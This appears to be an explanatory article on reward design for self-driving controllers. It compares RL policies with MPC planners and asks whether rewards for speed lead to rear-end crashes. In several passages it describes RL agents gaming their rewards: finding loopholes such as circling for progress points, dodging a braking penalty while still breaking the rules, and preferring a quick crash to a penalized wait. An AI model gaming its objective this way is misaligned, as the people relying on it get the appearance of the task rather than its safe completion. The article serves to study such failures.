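# Time efficiency and safety in learned and planned driving controllers, and whether rewards for speed cause rear-end crashes

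## Learned and planned controllers, and how each is told to save time

A self-driving car's motion controller is the software that decides, every fraction of a second, how hard to accelerate, brake and steer. Engineers build these controllers in two main ways. A learned controller is a driving policy, usually a neural network, trained by trial and error through reinforcement learning. A planned controller, or planner, repeatedly predicts the next few seconds of traffic and computes the safe trajectory that best meets its objective. The main planning method is model predictive control (MPC). Learned controllers have a reputation for driving faster and crashing more. A common explanation is that their training rewards them for saving time, which eventually leads them to hit the car in front. This is a hypothesis, and testing it starts with identifying where the design of each kind of controller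 favors speed.

*Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (Lubars, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of controller in a simulated highway merge. A car starts on a one-lane entrance ramp, about 160 metres before the ramp joins the highway. Highway traffic moves at 7 metres per second (25 km/h), with gaps of 3.4 to 9 metres between cars. The merging car is 5 metres long, so even the widest gap would leave it only 2 metres in front and 2 behind. In practice it can join only if a driver on the highway brakes a little to let it in. *A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* describes the general dilemma: waiting for a large gap slows everyone down, but forcing a way into a small one risks a collision or hard braking.

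### Learning when to go

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information the controller has at a given moment. In the ramp scene it consists of 20 numbers: the car's own position, speed and acceleration, and the relative position, relative speed and acceleration of the two nearest highway cars ahead and the two nearest behind, each with a flag for whether such a car is present. The action is what the controller chooses, here the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for the next 0.2 seconds. After each action the simulator returns a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the car merges, crashes, or reaches the 100-second time limit.

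A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that turns states into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over many possible futures of all the rewards still to come:

$$V_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(x_k,u_k)\;\middle|\;x_0=x\right],\qquad u_k=\pi(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $r$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.2 seconds (values chosen for illustration), a reward ten seconds away has about 60 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

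This formula scores a crash as a low number in the sum, on the same scale as a delay or an uncomfortable lurch, rather than forbidding it. Because the formula is an average, a policy that crashes once in many thousand merges can score higher than one that never crashes, if it saves enough time in the merges that go well. How rare the crashes must be depends on how heavily the reward penalizes them. Researchers have also worked on variants that add explicit safety limits, but Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of both methods, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, that the resulting policies tend to become either too timid or liable to break the limits anyway.

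Training itself is repetitive. The policy drives an episode with some random variation in its actions, the program records the states, actions and rewards, and an algorithm nudges the network's weights towards whatever earned more. Four algorithms recur in the driving literature:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the expected return of each action on a short fixed menu, such as "faster", "slower" or "change lane", and picks the highest.
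- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to output a continuous action, such as an exact jerk, and a second network to score it.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) improves the policy from freshly collected driving and caps how far each update can move it.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, so that the policy goes on exploring, and reuses old driving data.

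All four are "model-free", meaning that the policy contains no explicit forecast of what the traffic will do. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of the roughly 100 papers it surveyed were model-free.

### Planning when to go

A planner on the same ramp works out what to do as it drives, first predicting where every nearby car will be over a short horizon. Lubars and colleagues predicted 5 seconds ahead. The planner in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which ran on dozens of real test cars, looked at least 8 seconds or 200 metres ahead. The predictions can be crude. The intersection planner in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) predicts that every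 other vehicle will keep its current speed and heading.

It helps to draw the predictions as a graph with future time along one axis and distance along the car's own path on the other. Each highway car that will cross or occupy the path becomes a blocked region on this graph. Deciding when to merge then means drawing a line from "here, now" to the end of the horizon without touching a blocked region. Many lines will do, and the planner ranks them with a cost function. A generic version, close to the one in the ramp study, reads:

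$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big[\,w_v\,(v_k-v^*)^2+w_d\,\phi(d_k)+w_a\,a_k^2+w_j\,j_k^2\,\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max},\qquad d_k\ge d_{\text{safe}}$$

The first term penalizes any difference between the car's speed $v_k$ and a desired speed $v^*$. The second penalizes closeness through $\phi$, which grows as the distance $d_k$ to the nearest obstacle shrinks. The last two penalize acceleration and jerk, which passengers feel. The weights $w$ set the relative importance of these terms. The constraints below the sum require the car to follow a model $f$ of its physics, stay within the limits of its engine, brakes and steering, and keep at least $d_{\text{safe}}$ from everything else.

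The planner carries out only the first action of the best-scoring plan. It then measures the traffic again, discards the rest of the plan and solves the whole problem again. This procedure defines MPC, and recent papers such as *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) describe it in nearly the same words as older ones. Apollo's planner could react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, while Fan and colleagues estimate that a human driver takes about 300.

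Planners that share the name MPC treat the safety constraint quite differently. *LA-RL* (2025), a paper on highway driving, writes obstacle avoidance as a distance constraint, much as above, and *Closing the Loop* (2025) likewise includes the predicted paths of other road users in the constraints. If no trajectory satisfies a hard constraint, the solver returns nothing, so Reiter and colleagues describe the common practice of replacing the constraint with a very steep penalty. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* includes a version that limits only the controls, not the car's position. Rahmani and colleagues also have no collision constraint in the optimisation. When a predicted conflict is too close in time, their program replaces the desired speed with a ramp down to zero, which the optimiser then follows. The claim that a planner guarantees safety can therefore mean several things,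 and in each case the guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the prediction.

### Where the haste sits

In a learned controller, haste lives in the reward. Lubars and colleagues used

$$r = w_1 s - w_2 - w_3u^2$$

where $s$ is 1 for a successful merge and −1 for a crash, and $u$ is the jerk. The middle term, $w_2$, is a step penalty, a fixed amount that comes off at every time step until the episode ends. They set it at 0.02 per step of 0.2 seconds, so that ten seconds of waiting on the ramp cost one point before discounting. The penalty is the same whether the car stands still or rolls along at 20 metres per second. Only the length of the episode counts.

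The other common form is a speed reward, an amount that the program adds at every step and that grows with the car's speed. Highway-Env, a widely used set of small driving simulations, works this way. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page in its documentation gives the basic formula:

$$R = a\,\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}} - b\cdot\text{collision}$$

The designers deliberately left out any reward for keeping a safe distance. They want the controller to learn to do so because a car that follows too closely will occasionally hit a leader that brakes without warning. Whether it learns this depends on $a$, $b$ and how often leaders brake.

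How strongly a speed reward encourages a car to hurry depends on how the episode ends. If the episode lasts a fixed time, such as the 40 seconds of Highway-Env's highway task, more speed means more reward. On a route of fixed length, a reward equal to the car's speed each second gives the same total whether the car drives fast or slowly, because speed summed over time is distance. A car that covers 100 metres at 10 metres per second collects 10 points a second for 10 seconds, and at half the speed it collects 5 points a second for 20 seconds, so both total 100. On such a route, the incentive to hurry has to come from discounting, a time limit, or a formula that subtracts a minimum speed, as Highway-Env's does.

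Rahmani and colleagues train the learned part of their controller with a reward of $1.5\,v/v_{\max}$ per step (capped well above normal speeds), plus 0.2 per step for survival and up to 0.3 for staying in the middle of the lane. The reward table labels the first term "speed", but over a crossing of a given length it adds up to about the same total at any pace, and the other two terms slightly favour taking longer. Arriving early pays off mostly because the 20 points for reaching the destination are discounted over time and the episode has a time limit.

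Step penalties and speed rewards also have opposite effects when a crash ends the episode. With a speed reward, a crashing agent loses the reward it could still have earned, on top of the crash penalty, while with a step penalty it avoids further penalties. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, negative rewards are forbidden because an agent with no good way forward might come to prefer a quick collision to a long wait that is penalized at every step.

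Discounting encourages speed in any design, because a reward for arriving is worth more the sooner it comes. It also makes a crash ten seconds from now count less than a crash now. A low discount factor can therefore make a policy hurry and give little weight to later consequences, even if the reward has no term for time.

The weight $w_v$ and the target speed $v^*$ determine how strongly the planner favours going faster. In the ramp study, $w_v$ is 0.5 and $v^*$ is 30 metres per second, far above the surrounding traffic's 7. A stationary car therefore incurs a cost of 450 per second ($0.5\times 30^2$), and one that keeps pace with the traffic incurs about 265. Because the speed term is squared, the incentive to speed up is strongest when the car is slow. Going from 7 to 8 metres per second reduces the cost by 22.5 per second, while going from 28 to 29 reduces it by only 1.5. A step penalty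 does not vary with speed in this way. Above $v^*$, the term penalises further increases in speed, which an uncapped speed reward would not do.

With the published weights, no time saved within the planner's 5-second horizon can outweigh a predicted violation of the safe distance. The penalty for coming within the unsafe distance of another car is 10 million per second, or 3 million for a single 0.3-second step of the search, while the penalty for standing still for the entire horizon is 2,250. If this planner crashes, the likely fault is therefore in its forecast of the traffic or its model of the car, and lowering $w_v$ may do little to help. A learned policy may crash for similar reasons or because its reward made the risk worth taking, and the crash alone is not enough to tell which.

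### Fixed in training, recomputed on the road

At every step, the planner recalculates its compromise between speed, distance and comfort for the current traffic. If an engineer decides that the car drives too aggressively, they can lower $v^*$, and the next solution will reflect the change. A learned policy also responds to each new state, within a time that engineers can usually bound tightly, but the relative importance it gives these goals was set in the network's weights during training. To change it, someone has to change the reward and train again. In a table they call simplified, Reiter and colleagues describe MPC as requiring heavy computation on the road and little beforehand, and reinforcement learning as the reverse.

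Recomputing helps only as far as the forecast is right. On the ramp, the planner of Lubars and colleagues predicts the highway cars' motion once, without accounting for what the merging car is about to do. Its forecast therefore never includes a driver braking to let the car in, which the merge depends on in this traffic. A gap that would open if the merging car were a little more assertive looks closed at every re-solve, and with cautious settings a planner can stall. The learned policy doesn't need to forecast that driver's braking, because training exposed it to thousands of such drivers and so shaped its estimate of which actions earn reward.

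Learned controllers are weaker in out-of-distribution traffic, whose density, speed or layout differs from what the policy met in training. Reiter and colleagues write that learned policies can generalise to some extent, but that their behaviour is hardly predictable when they do. A policy that learned how aggressively it can drive among slow cars will drive the same way among fast ones, and no step in its operation checks whether that is still appropriate. Hybrid controllers, in which a learned part and a planner share the decision, are meant to combine the strengths of both. In the design by Rahmani and colleagues, for instance, the learned part chooses a target speed and the planner follows it.

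### The measures and the simulators

Comparisons of these controllers use a few measures. The collision rate is the share of test runs that end in a crash. A timeout is a run in which the car neither crashes nor reaches its goal in the allowed time. Collisions and timeouts should be reported together, because the collision rate alone makes a controller that never moves look good. The collision rate also doesn't show which vehicle hit the other, which matters for the claim that rewards for speed cause rear-end crashes. In a striking rear-end crash, the controlled car hits the vehicle ahead, and in a struck one, it is hit from behind. We would naturally suspect too much speed only in a striking crash.

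Time to goal is the average duration of a run. Studies commonly average over successful runs only, as Lubars and colleagues do, which can favour a reckless controller because the hard runs in which it crashed are left out.

Two measures describe how close a car comes to crashing. Headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres or in seconds of travel. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present motion. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car doing 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one doing 10, has a headway of 1.3 seconds and a time to collision of 4 seconds. If both cars are doing 15 metres per second and are 5 metres apart, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, but the headway is only a third of a second. A controller that uses only time to collision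 would detect no danger in this case until the car ahead braked.

Nearly all the testing happens in simulation, much of it in three simulators. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is an open-source traffic simulator developed mainly at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), according to DLR's *SUMO User Documentation*. DLR's *SUMO at a Glance* calls it microscopic, meaning that it moves each vehicle individually, in continuous space and discrete time steps. Highway-Env is smaller and simpler. In the default task on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, one controlled car drives among 50 others on a four-lane road and is rewarded for speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second. CARLA, the most lifelike of the three, runs on Unreal, a commercial game engine, and simulates weather, daylight, cameras and laser scanners. A controller in CARLA may therefore have to drive from images, whereas the car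 in the ramp study received the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 125 metres.

The test also depends on how the simulated drivers around the car behave. In the ramp study, SUMO's default driver model controls the highway traffic, and its drivers brake to avoid a collision whenever their deceleration limits allow. A policy that learns to save time among such drivers may partly be learning how much the car behind will brake to avoid hitting it.

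## What published rewards say a crash is worth

Most published driving rewards add reward for speed or progress and subtract a penalty for a crash. Among the roughly 100 CARLA papers in their survey, Delavari and colleagues list 72 with a collision term and 59 with a speed term. The speed terms include rewards for holding a target speed, which can slow a car down as well as speed it up. Only about eight of the papers reward the car for keeping its distance or for a long time to collision.

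The collision term is often crude. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen works that subtract the same fixed penalty for any collision. A scrape at walking pace then receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Eight of the works they cite reward velocity directly, two apply a step penalty, and thirteen add their terms together without weights. In an unweighted sum, the importance of a crash relative to a saved second depends entirely on the units and constants the designers chose.

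### Crashing, parking and arriving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and chose ten for close study, writing to the researchers for details missing from the publications. They estimated the undiscounted return that each reward function gives to three imaginary drives, without training or testing any controller. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked until time runs out, and in the third, it arrives safely.

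A driving reward should score arriving highest, then staying parked, then crashing. Of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could evaluate, seven score crashing above staying parked. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, which they say nobody should hold to real-world standards. The table lists six of the nine.

| Task | Payment for time or speed | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
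|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −0.01 per 0.2 s | −10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −0.1 per 0.1 s | −1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | speed in m/s (falling again above 5), less 0.1, per 0.1 s | −10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, paid by distance | 1 per metre | −0.00002 × damage (0 to 1) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, paid by speed | speed in km/h per 0.1 s | −100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
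| Highway with overtaking | up to 1 per frame, plus 0.5 per car overtaken | −10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |

Some of the penalties are tiny compared with the rewards for driving. On the roundabout, a car moving at 5 metres per second gains enough reward to offset the 10-point collision penalty in about a fifth of a second. In the town task that rewards distance, the damage term for a total wreck equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

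The intersection and crowd rewards get the order right, so for them Knox and colleagues asked how much risk would make driving and parking equally good. They treat driving as a gamble that ends in arrival with probability $p$ and in a crash otherwise, and look for the $p$ at which the gamble is worth the same as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrival}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

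The intersection reward, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, shows the arithmetic. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps of 0.2 seconds, so the car pays 0.2 points in step penalties and collects 1 point for arriving, a total of 0.8. A crash halfway costs 0.1 in step penalties and 10 for the collision. A parked car pays the step penalty for the full 20 seconds allowed and ends at −1. Solving for $p$ gives

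$$p=\frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)}=0.8349$$

At this point the car makes about five successful crossings for every crash. The crossing is 20 metres long, so the five crossings plus the half-crossing that ends in the crash add up to 0.11 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores higher than a car that never moves.

The crowd reward, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, is stricter and breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the printed result.)

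For comparison, Knox and colleagues plotted the distance per police-reported collision for American drivers aged 50 to 60, who crash least, and for those aged 16 and 17, who crash most. They also roughly estimated the figure for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the teenagers' risk by 37. Even under the crowd reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers is as good as a parked one. That would mean the drunk teenagers drive about 2,000 km per collision.

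The comparison is a little unfair because human averages include long stretches of empty road, while the simulated car drives only at an intersection. But even if the drunk teenage driver met just one intersection per kilometre and had every crash there, they would make about 2,000 crossings per collision, compared with five for the intersection reward.

Under the intersection reward, a car can crash almost one time in six and still outscore a parked car. An indifference point like this doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Fewer crashes always score better, other things equal, so training should push the rate well below one in six.

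The ranking test and the indifference point are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Several of the others bear on speed too:

- Reward shaping means paying for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as overtaking, instead of for the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, and none of the eight such papers they studied closely separated the hints from the true goal.
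- A loophole is a way to collect reward without doing the task. A car that earns points for progress might drive in circles.
- Trial-and-error design means adjusting the weights until the trained car looks good. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, which can hide how the reward would behave in traffic the designers never tried.

### The price of a saved second

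The audit compares driving with not driving. A similar calculation covers the narrower claim about rear-end crashes, which concerns a car that is already moving and can either hurry or hold back.

Suppose the reward charges $c$ points per second, pays $R$ for success and subtracts $K$ for a crash. A careful manoeuvre takes $t$ seconds and crashes with probability $p_0$. A hurried one saves $T$ seconds and adds $q$ to the crash probability. Their expected returns are

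$$\text{careful: }(1-p_0)R-p_0K-ct$$

$$\text{hurried: }(1-p_0-q)R-(p_0+q)K-c(t-T)$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $cT-q(R+K)$, so hurrying pays whenever

$$q<\frac{cT}{R+K}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even crash probability. $R$ appears beside $K$ because a car that crashes also loses the reward for arriving.

With the intersection reward, $c$ is 0.05 points per second and $R+K$ is 11. Pulling out two seconds sooner is therefore worth an added crash risk of up to 0.9 percentage points, or one extra crash in 110 crossings. That rate is far below the one crash in six from the audit, because two seconds are worth much less than the whole trip, but it is still far too high for a real car.

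Rewards of roughly this form are still used. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) combines a constant time penalty, a fixed reward for reaching a subgoal and a flat collision penalty with smaller guidance terms. In the ramp study by Lubars and colleagues, the reward for success and the penalty for a crash are the same size, so $R=K$.

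A crash can also lose a controller more than the collision penalty, because it forfeits the reward for arriving. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle. Leaving aside its smaller terms for speed and progress, a controller that hits a vehicle scores 35 points less than one that arrives, and most of that difference is the lost arrival reward. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is 15, which makes the difference 40 points, only a seventh more than for hitting a vehicle. Leaving the road also makes a difference of 40 points.

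The formula needs $c$ in points per second, and papers often don't give enough information to calculate it. A penalty of 0.01 per step is 0.05 points per second if each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and 0.1 points per second if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, and only one of them fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

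The derivation penalizes time as if a crashed run lasted as long as a completed one, and it leaves out discounting.

### What ends with the crash

In most of these tasks a crash ends the episode, and every later reward or penalty disappears with it. Let $g$ be the average reward per second of driving and $S$ the number of seconds of driving that the crash cuts off. The total loss from crashing is then

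$$L=R+K+gS$$

The last term, the future reward lost in a crash, is negative under a step penalty and positive under a speed reward. The same collision penalty can therefore deter crashes much more strongly under a speed reward than under a step penalty.

The roundabout reward in a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka shows how far the total loss from a crash can exceed the explicit penalties. It deducts 10 points for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane, and gives no bonus for arriving. But the car earns 49 points per second at its best speed, so a crash halfway round, which cuts off 12.5 seconds of driving, also loses it 612.5 points. The total loss is 623.5 points, which equals the gap between arriving and crashing in the audit.

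So a reward that gives 601.5 points to a crash still gives a moving car a strong reason to avoid one. It also gives the car little reason to hurry. Up to 5 metres per second, the speed rewards over a fixed route total the same at any speed. Without discounting, the only reason to arrive sooner is the small step penalty of 1 point per second. Driving at 5 metres per second instead of 4 saves 6.25 seconds, and therefore 6.25 points. Since a crash loses 623.5 points, that saving justifies an added crash risk of about 1 per cent, or 0.16 per cent for each second saved.

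The intersection reward justifies a crash risk of about 0.45 per cent for each second saved, nearly three times as much, although it puts crashing, parking and arriving in the correct order. The audit's ranking test is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward encourages haste. The risk a reward justifies also depends on when the danger occurs. In the last metre of the roundabout route, the car has no future reward left to lose, so a crash subtracts only the 11 points of explicit penalties. Saving one second would then justify a 9 per cent risk of crashing.

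Some experimental evidence supports the idea that future reward makes a car cautious. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early version of a highway reward that gave the car points for every second it kept moving, at whatever speed. The car learned to avoid collisions but drove too conservatively, so the researchers added a reward for high speed. This is a brief design note, not a controlled comparison, but it matches what we would expect from the formula, since the car could collect more points by surviving longer but not by driving faster.

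*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) deliberately makes some crashes forfeit future rewards as well as incur a penalty. Cars earn 0.25 points for each waypoint they reach. The collision penalty is a randomly drawn amount, increased by a tenth of that amount for every metre per second of speed. If the drawn amount is 0.5 or more, the collision also ends the run. At 10 metres per second, a draw of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, the value of four waypoints. On a long route, the waypoints the car never reaches could easily be worth more than that.

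A step penalty can make a controller prefer a quick crash to a long wait, a problem that Highway-Env's designers guard against. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues gives the example of a stationary obstacle that blocks the car's path. At the intersection reward's rate of 0.05 points per second, the car would have to wait 200 seconds to lose the 10 points that a collision deducts, but the episode ends after 20 seconds. With a heavier step penalty or a longer time limit, crashing could lose fewer points than waiting.

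### A crash five seconds away

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, twice as many as in the earlier example, five seconds contain 50 steps, and

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$$

A crash five seconds away therefore counts for about 60 per cent of its nominal penalty. This favours haste when the benefit comes before the danger, as when a car closes up on its leader to gain speed. If the speed reward comes immediately and the possible crash five seconds later, the break-even crash probability rises by a factor of about 1.65.

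The effect of discounting depends heavily on the length of a step, which varies a good deal across the audited papers. With the roundabout reward, the discount factor of 0.99 applies every 0.4 seconds, so a crash five seconds away keeps 88 per cent of its weight. In the racing game, which runs at 30 steps per second, the same factor leaves such a crash with about 22 per cent.

The speed-based town reward has a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps per second, so a reward or penalty five seconds away keeps only 0.5 per cent of its value. One that is two seconds away keeps 12 per cent, and a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about two seconds to stop under hard braking. A controller that maximized this discounted return would therefore give little weight to a crash until it was almost too late to prevent it.

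Discounting also limits the total penalty for waiting. A step penalty $w$ that continues forever adds up to $w/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100w$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. For the intersection reward, this total is 1 point, far less than the 10-point collision penalty. A low discount factor thus makes a car less likely to crash to avoid further waiting penalties at a blocked road, but more likely to take risks whose consequences come later.

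Designers can remove some of the distortion. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds but scores driving in stretches of 32 steps. If the car crashes or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area during a stretch, the return for the whole stretch becomes −5, so a crash at the end of the 3.2 seconds carries the same penalty as one at the beginning. The rule also discards any value the training algorithm would have assigned to the time after the stretch.

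### Raising the penalty

The obvious remedy is to make $K$ larger. For the intersection reward to break even at the drunk teenagers' rate of one collision per 2,000 km, the car would need about 100,000 successful crossings for each crash. If a successful crossing still earned 1 point, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. Saving a second would then justify an added crash risk of less than one in three million.

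A reward like that is very hard to learn from. Early in training, a controller that crashes in half its attempts averages about −90,000 points, while a parked car gets −1. Even a policy that crashes once in 10,000 crossings scores worse than the parked car. Training would push the controller towards standing still, and it would then get no more experience of driving.

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a strict penalty could leave a car stuck not moving. They accept that this could happen but attribute the problem to the training process rather than the penalty, since they think a poor driver should stay parked. They suggest, without testing either idea, starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

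*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a collision penalty large enough to outweigh every other goal, even when the passenger asks for fast driving. It reports more difficulty with separate penalties for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. With long distances the car stopped too early, and with shorter ones it learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rules. Penalties meant to make a car careful can therefore make it too cautious or teach it to avoid the penalty without driving safely, though these results don't measure the effect of the collision penalty itself.

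Another option is to make the penalty depend on speed, as the crowd reward does. A car that can no longer avoid a collision can then still reduce its penalty by braking. The usual formulas use the car's own speed, which is a poor measure of how severe a rear-end crash is. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a car ahead travelling at 14, the impact is slight, but the penalty is the same as for hitting a wall at 15.

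### Charging for closeness

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, keep the collision penalty and add a charge for getting too close, which the car pays at every step. The controller gets a warning well before anything touches. Their penalty for being near another vehicle is

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{\left(1+s_x^{\,m}+s_y^{\,n}\right)^{h}},\qquad s_x=\frac{|d_x|-c_x}{r_x},\qquad s_y=\frac{|d_y|-c_y}{r_y}$$

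Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the distances between the centres of the two vehicles, along and across the road. $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the distances at which their bodies would touch, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the clearances the designers want. $s_x$ and $s_y$ measure each gap as a multiple of the desired clearance, and the exponents $m$, $n$ and $h$ control how sharply the penalty falls. For a car directly ahead, taking the sideways term as zero, the penalty is 1 at contact, about 0.78 at half the desired clearance, about 0.06 at the full clearance, and almost zero at one and a half times the clearance.

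Abouelazm and colleagues calculate this penalty twice and give each result half the weight. One version uses fixed clearances, 2 metres along the road and 0.5 across it. The other adapts the clearance to the motion of both vehicles, using a worst case borrowed from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for safe distances. For a car following another, the desired gap is

$$r_x=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

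In the formula, the leader brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}=8$ metres per second squared. The follower keeps accelerating at $a=6$ for a reaction time $\rho$ of 0.3 seconds, then brakes at only $b_{\min}=4$. When both cars are travelling at 4 metres per second, the required gap is 4.7 metres. For crossing traffic, a penalty that starts at seven seconds to collision replaces the adaptive version. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

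The reward for progress is at most 1 point per step, at the top speed of 6 metres per second, and the risk penalty also reaches 1. At 4 metres per second the car gets 0.67 points for progress. It loses about 0.40 points if it follows 2.3 metres behind its leader, but only 0.03 at 4.7 metres. Dropping back and then driving at the same speed therefore more than doubles its net reward per step. The car gets up to 50 points for arriving, loses between 25 and 50 for a crash, depending on its speed, and loses 50 for leaving the road. There is no penalty for a timeout, so the car has no reason to avoid a long but necessary wait.

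Abouelazm and colleagues trained the controllers on seven intersections without traffic lights in CARLA and tested them on three others. The controllers learned with DQN from camera and laser-scanner data. They chose a target speed and a sideways position in the lane, and a separate planner produced the trajectory. The table compares a reward for progress, rule-following, driving style and comfort with the same reward plus the risk penalty. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

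| Traffic density | Risk charge | Success | Collision | Off-road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
| 0.5 | yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | no | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 0.75 | yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | no | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

The collision rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or roughly two-fifths. But the cars now left the road in 7 to 13 per cent of runs, which they had almost never done before. The combined rate of collisions and road departures therefore fell by only about 11 points. The controller could choose its sideways position, so it probably learned to gain clearance by moving over, sometimes too far. Knox and colleagues warn that reward shaping can have this kind of side effect, and one of their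 examples is a reward for distance from other vehicles.

Average speed barely changed, and timeouts stayed at or below 1 per cent, so the cars rarely froze. In these tests, the reward for progress didn't determine the crash rate by itself, because adding a penalty for closeness led to far fewer crashes with the same progress reward. Even the better controller crashed in a fifth to two-fifths of its runs. The collision figures combine crashes into other vehicles with crashes into stationary obstacles, so they can't be used to count rear-end crashes.

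## Car following: how haste can end in a rear-end crash

A car that follows another at the same speed hits it only if the leader slows down and the gap is too short. How short is too short depends on how far each car travels before it stops. Suppose both cars are moving at speed $v$. The leader brakes at $b_{\text{lead}}$ and stops after $v^2/2b_{\text{lead}}$ metres. The follower takes $\rho$ seconds to react, brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$, and stops after $v\rho+v^2/2b_{\text{own}}$ metres. The gap has to cover the difference:

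$$d=v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{1}{b_{\text{lead}}}\right)$$

This is a simpler version of the gap that Abouelazm and colleagues built into their risk penalty.

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the follower reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the leader brakes at 8, the follower needs a gap of about 34 metres, or 1.1 seconds. It travels 15 metres before it starts braking, and its weaker brakes add 18.75 metres. If both cars could brake equally hard, 15 metres would be enough. With the weaker brakes and a human driver who takes a full second to react, the follower would need 49 metres.

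The formula compares stopping positions, so it applies when the follower's brakes are no better than the leader's. A follower with better brakes comes closest to the leader while both cars are still moving. With the two braking rates swapped, the gap shrinks by only 3 metres before it grows.

Suppose the follower keeps a gap of 10 metres instead of 34. If the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the cars collide about 2.1 seconds later, with the follower going 7.2 metres per second (26 km/h) faster than the leader. But if the leader brakes at 5.6 metres per second squared or less, 10 metres is enough. A controller could therefore follow this closely for a very long time without a crash if nobody ahead makes an emergency stop.

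### What a shorter gap saves

Cutting the gap from 34 metres to 10 moves the car forward by 24 metres, which saves 0.8 seconds at 30 metres per second. The car then has to drive at the leader's speed, so it arrives 0.8 seconds earlier whether the trip lasts a minute or an hour, but the danger lasts for as long as the car stays close.

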